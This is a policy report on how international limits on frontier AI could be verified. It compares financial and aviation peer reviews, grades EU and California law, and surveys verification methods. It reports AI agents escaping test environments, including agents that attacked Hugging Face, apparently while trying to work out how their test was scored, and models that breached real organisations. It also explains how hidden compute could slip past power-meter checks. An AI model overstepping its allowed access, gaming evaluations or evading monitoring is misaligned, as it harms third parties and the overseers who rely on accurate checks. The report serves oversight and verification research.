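ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern" when its auditors find that a state has allowed an operator to fly without meeting minimum requirements and the state does not correct this quickly. It did so for Thailand in June 2015, mainly because the regulator had not certified airlines properly. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The auditors had found a fault in practice, and Thailand had to redo the certification work rather than only amend its law.

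ICAO's audits did not prevent the failures in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had approved the aircraft in 2017 without fully understanding a flight control system that contributed to both crashes, and had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. The United States scored well above the world average, based largely on a 2007 audit. ICAO's auditors examine whether a regulator has sound certification procedures, but they do not repeat its technical analysis of an aircraft.

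### The four reviews compared

Some writers on AI governance have proposed copying parts of these bodies. The table compares them with the Basel Committee's jurisdictional assessments.

| | Basel Committee | FSAP | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | Binding rules for banks | Supervision, crisis planning and risks to the financial system | Laws and their results, graded separately | A state's oversight of aviation |
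| Access | Published rules, authorities' answers, data from sampled banks | Officials, banks, and some confidential files and data if the authorities agree | Officials and private firms, case statistics, usually a visit of about two weeks | Regulator's records and staff, with some visits to operators |
| Frequency | Usually once for each standard | About every five years for the most important financial sectors | About ten years in the last round, now six | Varies with risk |
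| Consequence | Published grade | Published recommendations | Published grades and possible grey or black listing | Published scores and safety warnings, sometimes followed by flight restrictions |
| Known misses | Exempt status of SVB; capital relief for Credit Suisse | Ireland (2006), Iceland (2008) | Danske Bank in Estonia | Boeing 737 MAX certification |

The three broader reviews can find weak enforcement, but their reviewers see only a sample of the regulator's work at one point in time. SVB went from a mid-sized bank to failure within four years, which is less than the typical interval between visits. More frequent reviews would help only if the reviewers also asked for the right records. A dated list of each large bank's unresolved findings would have made SVB stand out from its peers.

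Publishing such a list could cause a bank run, however. If customers had learned in 2022 that SVB had three times as many open findings as similar banks, they might have withdrawn their money then. A supervisor could show the list to foreign reviewers in confidence and publish only national figures, such as the average time banks take to correct a fault. But this would weaken the public pressure that helped change Thailand's oversight, and outsiders would again have to trust the reviewers' judgement of evidence they could not see.

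## Would a review of national laws verify limits on frontier AI?

A review of national laws could show which countries had written a limit on frontier AI into binding rules and which authorities had the power to enforce it, but not whether any developer had kept to the limit. This gap is usually tolerable in banking, because supervisors inspect banks all the time and one bank's shortfall rarely defeats the purpose of the standard. With frontier AI, there might be no such inspections, and a single developer's breach might defeat the purpose of the limit.

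### The case for certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards, each national regulator would apply them to the developers in its country, and the organisation would check the regulators. The Basel Committee has only published grades to rely on, but under this proposal countries would back the certificate with trade restrictions. They would refuse imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries the specialised chips that AI needs.

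The main attraction of the proposal is that it protects developers' secrets. To check a frontier developer properly, an inspector may need to see its training methods or its model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the system. Few governments would show either to officials from a rival country. Under the proposal, only the home regulator sees them, and it acts as a "firewall" between the developer and the international organisation. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies instead.

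The trade restrictions address a different problem, which is that each government would rather leave the burden of punishing a country that breaks an agreement to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of the certificate, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the agreement. Co-author Ben Harack's slides, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024), restate the case and list a regulatory "race to the bottom" among the reasons for acting internationally. The same worry about competition helped bring about the Basel reviews.

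The organisation would compare countries' laws and also judge whether each country can reliably enforce them, probably with a test of results like the one that evaluators use for money laundering controls. A review that copied only the Basel Committee's method would omit the judgement about enforcement. Trager and colleagues support their model by citing the 76% of countries that complied with the money laundering standards by 2022, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the figure describes laws, not results.

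The firewall also weakens the certificate, because the more information a home regulator keeps to itself, the less the international organisation can check. The organisation may have to accept the regulator's word that a developer obeyed. The Basel team that reviewed the EU also relied on figures it had not checked, but only to estimate the effect of known gaps in the law, whereas an AI certifier would be relying on the regulator for its main finding.

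Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures in certification schemes. Holders may display a certificate without meeting its requirements, or the scheme may not achieve its goal even when holders follow it. A country could likewise pass a law and not enforce it, or enforce a limit that dangerous systems no longer exceed.

For a good grade on a country's law to be evidence that developers respect the limit, four premises have to hold:

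1. Negotiators can write the limit as a standard that national laws can copy.
2. Those laws bind every developer that could break the limit.
3. National authorities detect breaches and correct them.
4. A breach does only tolerable harm before someone corrects it.

### Can negotiators write a limit that laws can copy?

Basel III sets numbers that legislators can copy, such as a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5%. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and it means the same in every country. A high threshold also exempts small companies, because only the richest developers can afford training runs that exceed it.

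But compute measures the size of a training run and not the danger of the result. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) to reach some dangerous ability, and the law sets its limit there. If researchers then find a method that is ten times as efficient, the same ability costs

10^26 ÷ 10 = 10^25 operations,

and the developer can reach it without coming near the limit. The law has become ten times weaker although no legislator has touched it, and a reviewer who compared it with the international standard would still find a perfect match.

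Trager and colleagues accept that the threshold would need regular adjustment. Their illustrative figure in 2023 was 10^24 operations, and two years later California chose one a hundred times higher. To set the right figure, negotiators would need to know how efficient the best methods are, but developers and their governments have reasons to conceal this. A regulator could learn some of it by comparing how much compute various models used with how well they did on tests, without learning the methods themselves.

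Reviewers would struggle to keep up with AI limits that changed often. The Basel Committee does not assess standards that it is still revising, and an assessment takes about a year. If negotiators changed an AI threshold every year, most grades would refer to an old version by the time they were published.

A limit could instead name the dangerous ability, for example by forbidding the release of any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This is closer to what people fear. Countries could easily copy the same wording into law but apply very different tests, just as two banks under identical rules can estimate very different risks for the same loan. The standard would have to include the test, which would need updating too.

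So negotiators can probably write a limit on compute that national laws can copy, as long as they keep revising it. A limit on abilities would be much harder to write in a form that laws can copy.

### Would the laws bind every developer?

A company generally needs a licence to take deposits, so a bank supervisor has a list of the firms it must watch. Legislators can still leave important banks out of the rules, as the United States did with Silicon Valley Bank when it raised the thresholds for coverage. Frontier AI would be easier to supervise in one respect, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. But no country yet has a complete list of large training runs.

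Governments are the hardest developers to include. The certification scheme would cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study that compares published AI rules, also excludes defence, because many military rules are secret and their "absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence". A foreign reviewer would also struggle to tell whether a rule was secret or did not exist. If a defence ministry trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, the country could still get the top grade in a review of its civilian law.

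That study also excludes companies' voluntary commitments and court decisions. A Basel assessor would ignore most voluntary commitments too, but would ask whether a court was likely to uphold a rule. This question is hard to answer for AI laws because most are so recent that courts have issued few judgments on them.

Developers could also avoid a limit by renting computers in a country that has not adopted it, whereas a bank that wants local deposits has to accept the local supervisor. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres above a certain size, for instance 1,000 advanced chips, and forbidding them to serve unlicensed developers. Together with export controls on chips, this could make access to computers work somewhat like a banking licence. The scheme depends on most of the world's advanced chips being in countries that take part.

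Reaching everyone who might use a finished model is harder still. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief or a customer with a copy may need only modest equipment. A ban on certain uses therefore has to bind anyone who can get the weights, not just the small number of companies that a ceiling on training has to bind.

### A trial assessment of the EU and California

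Suppose governments had agreed on a standard with two rules. A developer must obtain a licence before it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. An outside evaluator must test the model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it or uses it extensively for its own work.

This standard is invented, and neither the EU nor California set out to implement anything like it, so a low grade is not a criticism of their laws. They are used here as examples of what reviewers would have to read in December 2026.

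In the EU, the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The text that legislators adopted in 2024 presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

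California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

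The table grades the gaps on the Basel Committee's current scale. The grades are provisional because they come from the texts alone.

| Part of the invented standard | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Stricter, at 10^25. **Compliant** | Same threshold, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. **Largely compliant** |
| Licence before training | No licence, but the provider must notify the Commission. **Non-compliant** | No licence. **Non-compliant** |
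| Outside evaluation | Providers must evaluate but may do so themselves, and the Commission can run its own tests. **Partially non-compliant** | Developers must disclose how far outsiders took part. **Non-compliant** |
| Internal use | Mostly outside the Act if the provider never markets the model. **Non-compliant** | Developers must assess the risks and send summaries to the state. **Partially non-compliant** |

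#### How each law counts compute

Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The total is

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26.

California counts both stages, so this is a frontier model there. It would not be one under a law that counted only the original run. The recitals, or explanatory notes, at the front of the EU's Act also count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. SB 53 does not mention that compute, so a reviewer would have to ask the Californian authorities how they treat it.

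The revenue test leaves a wider gap, because a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a model above the threshold and still avoid most of the duties. There may be no such company today, but the Basel method would require the team to consider whether one is likely to appear within three years.

#### Outside evaluation

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and to state how far they were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that they were not involved at all. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems. Legislators left both out of SB 53, so the gap is deliberate, like the EU's capital discount for small businesses. Governments seldom closed deliberate gaps after the Basel reviews.

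In the EU, a code of practice published in 2025 calls for independent evaluators in many cases. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but others may decline to sign and show compliance in another way. An assessor who applied the Basel Committee's seven tests for binding rules could not treat the code as a legal requirement, even if every leading developer followed it.

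California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own published plan, which makes the plan binding. But the developer decides what goes into the plan, including which abilities count as dangerous. This is like letting each bank choose its own minimum capital ratio and then penalising it for falling below that ratio. The developer can also change the plan at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the plan would probably fail the test that a rule's substance should stay in force for the foreseeable future.

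#### Internal use

Companies can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. California's law covers this use better than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer's plan must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A provider that intends to sell a model will still have to prepare for its duties before then, but most of those duties may not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

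#### The overall grades

Under the Basel Committee's one-notch guideline, both laws would normally get "partially non-compliant" at best. Because the licence is central to the invented standard, a review team could easily justify grading both "non-compliant".

California is also only one state. A review of the United States would have to determine what binds a developer that has no business in California, and then decide whether a patchwork of state laws can count as a national rule. The Basel Committee rarely faces this problem, because federal agencies write the main capital rules for American banks.

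### The figures that assessors would not have

To estimate the impact of these gaps, as the Basel method requires, a team would need a list of all training runs near or above the threshold. For each run it would have to know:

- who carried it out, and in which data centres
- how many operations it used, including later training
- whether the developer released the model, used it internally or both
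- who evaluated the model, when, and what they found

Without such a list, the team could not tell whether a gap in the law mattered. Suppose that ten runs exceed 10^26 operations in a year. The developers release six of the models, each trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and keep the other four for internal use. If a law covers only released models, it misses

4 ÷ 10 = 40%

of the runs. Now suppose that the four internal models each used 2 × 10^27 operations, ten times as much as the others. The released models then account for 1.2 × 10^27 operations in total and the internal ones for 8 × 10^27, so the law misses

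8 ÷ 9.2 = 87%

of the compute. A team that knew only the number of models would underestimate the gap, and a team that knew neither figure could not estimate it at all.

Even with the full list, the team would have no equivalent of the CET1 ratio. A Basel team can recalculate a bank's ratio, and people in banking broadly agree on what a drop of one percentage point means. There is no agreed formula for how much a missing evaluation raises the chance of a disaster. The reviewers would have to judge most AI deviations the way the Basel Committee judges those it cannot quantify, by discussing how many developers the gap affects and how serious the consequences might be.

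Some of the missing facts exist in confidential files. Developers give California confidential summaries of internal risks, which the law exempts from public records requests. They can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, although they must keep the full versions for five years. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on serious incidents, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information. A foreign reviewer who read everything California publishes would still not learn how many large models a particular company had trained.

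In place of the missing data, reviewers of AI rules might count the chips each developer owns. The count would give an upper limit on what the developer could have trained, but wouldn't show what it did train. If the reviewers graded conservatively when evidence was poor, as the Basel Committee advises, almost every country would get a low grade, so the reviewers would be under pressure to accept the developers' own assurances.

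### Do authorities find the breaches?

Bank supervisors can demand records, enter the premises and, as a last resort, close the bank. Even with these powers and decades of practice, they took too long to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank. AI authorities are starting with less. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

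The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California's Office of Emergency Services relies more on what developers, their employees and the public report to it. In many other countries, a national AI institute can test a model only if the developer agrees.

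In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs) reached outside systems while being tested or trained. The incidents involved Hugging Face, an Australian Medicare portal, and tests by Anthropic and Google. None breached an international limit on frontier AI, because governments had not agreed on one, but they are evidence of how people find out what a developer's systems have done.

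#### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began.

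METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Investigators could reconstruct all this because they had records of what the agents had written and done.

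#### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The earliest breach dated back to April, so at least three months passed before the public knew, although Anthropic may have known sooner. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

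#### What a review of laws could have found

A peer reviewer could not have discovered either company's breaches, because the reviewer would have been reading statutes, and no statute changed when the agents left their test environments. National authorities do not seem to have been the first to report the breaches either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, but both companies had already made their incidents public.

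However, a careful reviewer could have noticed in advance that such incidents might not have to be reported in California. The duty to report covers three kinds of harmful event: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company and hurts nobody could easily fall outside all four categories.

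Another weakness is that the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, not the day it happens. If a company took three months to notice that its agents had broken into someone else's computers, it could report the breach two weeks later and still be on time.

These cases suggest that the first evidence of a breach will usually come from someone with access to the systems involved. But they are not a fair sample of all incidents, since nobody can count the ones that neither the victim nor the developer noticed or disclosed.

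### How much harm can one breach do?

Suppose that ten developers can train models above an international limit, and that each has a 95% chance of complying in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is

0.95^10 = 0.60, or 60%.

There is then a 40% chance that at least one of them breaks the limit, even though each is very likely to obey. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each would need a probability of

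0.95^(1/10) = 0.995, or 99.5%.

The 95% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. Independence is also doubtful, because developers watch one another, and if one breaks the limit, its rivals may feel they have to follow. When breaches tend to happen together, the chance of a year without any is higher than 60%, but a year with one breach is likely to have several. However the developers' decisions are related, the chance that all ten comply must be between 50% and 95%.

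How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. If governments want to slow the whole industry, they achieve most of their aim when nine developers out of ten comply. But a single breach may defeat an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of system, because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control.

Banking standards are mostly of the first kind. If one bank in ten overstates its capital ratio, the other nine still have the capital they report, and the supervisor can make the tenth raise more capital. A single failure can be very expensive, but governments have ways to contain it, such as the takeover that Switzerland arranged for Credit Suisse. But an AI developer cannot take back a model once someone has copied the weights. Trager and colleagues point out that a model is a set of digital files that fits on an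 ordinary storage device and can cross a border over the internet.

The premise that someone can correct a breach in time is quite plausible for limits on training. A large training run can take weeks or months, and exceeding a compute ceiling does no harm by itself. An authority that found out halfway through could order the developer to stop, and the only loss would be the electricity used. The premise is much weaker for limits on releasing or using a model. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, well before any regulator could have expected a report.

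### What a review of laws is still good for

A defender of rule reviews can reply that this is too much to expect of them. If a country has no law against oversized training runs, its developers have no legal reason to avoid them, and an authority without the right to demand records cannot find out what developers are doing. A review can reveal both failings without access to trade secrets. The trial assessment established from published texts alone that neither the EU nor California requires a licence, that the AI Act largely does not cover models a company never sells, and that California's duty to report incidents has large gaps.

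Reviewers could examine an authority's powers in the same way, asking whether it may inspect a data centre, obtain the records of a training run, order a developer to stop, and impose a penalty large enough to deter violations. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which comes to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but the law caps them at $1 million per violation. A company that expected to earn more than that from a violation might break the law and pay the penalty.

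The reply is correct but incomplete. A failing grade would be strong evidence that a country had not secured the limit, and some failings would be easy to fix. Swiss and Chinese regulators corrected dozens of points while Basel assessors were still at work, and an AI regulator could probably clarify how to count compute just as quickly. A passing grade would be much weaker evidence that the limit would hold, because a developer could still secretly exceed it the next day.

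Trade restrictions would give governments a stronger reason to pass laws that they did not mean to enforce. A bank regulator gains some prestige from a good Basel grade, but under the certification proposal a country would gain access to advanced chips and foreign markets. A mistaken certificate would let chips reach the developers that the limit was meant to restrain. Reviewers would also hesitate to fail a leading AI country, since its trading partners would then have to give up its products. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that the stronger version of their agreement could unravel if a few key markets left.

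## What evidence about AI developers' conduct would be needed?

The evidence needed depends on what the limit restricts. To verify a ceiling on training compute, inspectors would have to find the large collections of AI chips and work out what they ran. To verify a ban on a dangerous ability, they would have to test the model, and to verify a safeguard, someone would have to watch it operate inside the company. By December 2026 outside evaluators had completed several checks at leading developers, but all were done with the developers' permission and none tested compliance with a binding international limit. Most of the technical methods that rival states would need to check each other still require years of research.

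### What inspectors would have to observe

| Limit | What they would have to observe | Where | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | The operations used in each large run, including later training, and the absence of unlisted runs | Every data centre with enough chips | Before a run passes the ceiling |
| Ban on a dangerous ability | Tests of the model by people who try hard to bring out the ability | At the developer, including on unreleased versions | Before release or heavy internal use |
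| Required safeguard, such as isolating AI agents during tests | The safeguard in daily operation, and records of its failures | Inside the developer's own systems | Within hours or days |

The deadlines depend on how fast a breach does harm. A training run that will pass the ceiling may take months, so a monthly report could arrive in time. But OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face in three days, so a yearly audit of OpenAI's test environments could have come eleven months too late.

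A ban on an ability is the hardest of these limits to verify, because testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds at a forbidden task in 1% of attempts. The chance that testers see no success at all is

0.99^100 = 37% after 100 attempts

0.99^300 = 5% after 300 attempts.

Even 300 failures by testers are reassuring only if they tried what a determined user would try. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to generalize beyond the test settings.

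Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verification into four questions:

- Did the developer's declared training produce the model as claimed?
- Do the model, its data and its code have the properties that the rule requires?
- Can the developer account for everything its known data centres did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

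A developer could answer the first three questions well and still break the limit in a building nobody has listed. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect answers to all four would not show that the rule prevents the harm it was written for.

### The main methods

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Access needed | Usable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Who owns the chips, where they are and the most they could compute | What the chips ran | Producers' and owners' records, with spot checks | Partly |
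| Remote observation | Large sites with heavy cooling and power use | Small sites, and the work inside any site | None | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspection of training records | What the developer says it did | False or missing records | Code, logs and saved versions of the model | Yes, with consent or legal powers |
| Partial re-running of training | Whether the records match the model | Work left out of the records | The same records, the training data and trusted computers | Not yet between rival states |
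| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | Most of what the software does | Entry to the data centre | Yes for counting chips, not reliably for measuring their work |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Daily conduct, unreleased models and failed safeguards | Whatever the company keeps off limits | Close to an employee's | Yes, with consent |
| Independent audits | Whether a company met stated criteria | Events between audits, and weak criteria | Documents, staff and samples of data | Partly, since auditors have no agreed criteria |
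| Protected reporting by employees | Breaches that staff know about | Breaches known only to a few loyal people | A safe channel and legal protection | Yes |

#### Finding the chips

Chip accounting borrows from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare a state's declared stock of material with what they find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a version in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier, and governments report the locations of the chips and the machines that make them to an international organisation.

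Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and could stop production if tracking failed.

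Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities and had no legal powers, so a government inspectorate could do better, but it would start without knowing where most of the chips are.

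Satellites can help, mainly because data centres need a lot of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of NVIDIA's H100 type. Suppose a data centre of that size does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on each chip. Together the chips do 4 × 10^18, and the time they need to reach the previous section's ceiling of 10^26 operations is

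10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

A site at the edge of what satellites can detect could therefore break the limit in under ten months. If better training methods forced governments to lower the limit to 10^25, the same site would need only 29 days, and much smaller sites would become a concern. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

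#### Working out what the chips ran

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can compare what it could have computed with what the developer says it computed. The constructed site could do 10^26 operations in 290 days. If the developer declares 7 × 10^25, the remaining 3 × 10^25 may be idle time or a run the developer left out.

A verifier could start with the training records that developers keep, which include their code, data, settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). To test whether the records are true, the verifier can repeat part of the training, an idea for which Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 work by Yonadav Shavit. The verifier picks two checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one with the recorded data and settings, and checks whether the result matches the later one.

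The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the records cover 1,000 stretches, of which 50 are false, and the verifier re-runs 60 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false stretch is about

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%,

for 6% of the original computing. If only one stretch in the thousand is false, the chance falls to 6%. The method is therefore good at exposing large fabrications and poor at exposing small ones. It also needs computers that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to recognise code and data that someone has designed to pass such a check.

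Re-running confirms the work that the developer declared, but it does not account for the missing 3 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors might try to account for them with power meters, since computing uses electricity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used an older NVIDIA chip to test how much hidden work such readings could rule out. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A deliberately disguised workload that used the expected amount of energy could hide at least 41%. For the constructed site, 41% is 4.1 × 10^25 operations, so the meters could not rule out a secret run that accounted for all the missing work.

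The same researchers found that the readings were much more useful when combined with other checks. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work and the developer had to accept the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the share it could hide fell to 5.9%, or about 6 × 10^24 operations in the example.

Another approach is to record the data that enter and leave a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would help check declared work and account for known sites, but they would not reveal hidden sites or show whether the declared work complied with the rules.

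Methods built into the chips could eventually be the most precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feasibility of many such mechanisms and finds that most of those best suited to a treaty need more research or are speculative, while those that companies could deploy now would be of limited use for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is similarly cautious about readiness, but considers verification of many agreements feasible at short notice if governments have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate.

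These positions are compatible because inspectors who can't tell what a group of chips is doing can switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This would prevent the chips from being used for training, though it would be expensive for the owner.

#### Entering the data centre

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and attach seals that show whether anyone has moved the equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and co-authors, 2024) cites precedents from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and inspectors under the treaty that bans nuclear tests could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

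Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. One of the seven, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also includes tamper-proof cameras and "challenge" inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a breach.

### Evidence from people inside the company

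An employee may know that a model passed a dangerous test, or that a manager switched off a safeguard to save time, when no sensor at the data centre would register anything unusual. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in effect because they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

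1 − 0.9^20 = 88% if 20 people know

1 − 0.9^3 = 27% if three people know.

A large secret training run would probably need the larger group, while a decision to ignore a bad test result might need only the smaller one.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, since one event can frighten a whole workforce. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Staff may be safer reporting to a public authority, and the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for such reports, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from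 August 2*.

Staff may be even more important if governments restrict research rather than training, because an experiment that needs few chips leaves little for a satellite or a power meter to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for months with access close to an employee's. An auditor checks a company against stated criteria, usually for a fixed period. Embedded evaluators are better placed to notice when a safeguard briefly fails, while an auditor can give a clearer verdict if the criteria are good. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs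 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). One difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. As at Silicon Valley Bank, findings achieve little unless someone with legal powers acts on them in time.

### Completed checks and promises

By December 2026, METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had carried out most of the completed and publicly reported checks on developers' internal conduct.

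| Check by METR | Developers | What it found or produced |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot assessment of AI agents used internally, February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | A joint risk report |
| Review of a published risk report, May 2026 | Anthropic | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI | A reconstruction of what the agents did |
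| Study of the speed of AI development, November 2026 | Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast as before |

For the pilot, the developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's analysis of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, partly because Anthropic relied on a small, loosely framed staff survey.

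The Hugging Face investigation was less thorough than its detailed findings might suggest. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators, two from METR and one from another non-profit, had six days on site in total and left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

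The November study is the best evidence so far of what long access can add. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which nobody could have established from that report alone.

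But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may be right, but relying on METR's judgement requires more trust from readers than relying on a published calculation would.

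#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. The terms that followed were quite different.

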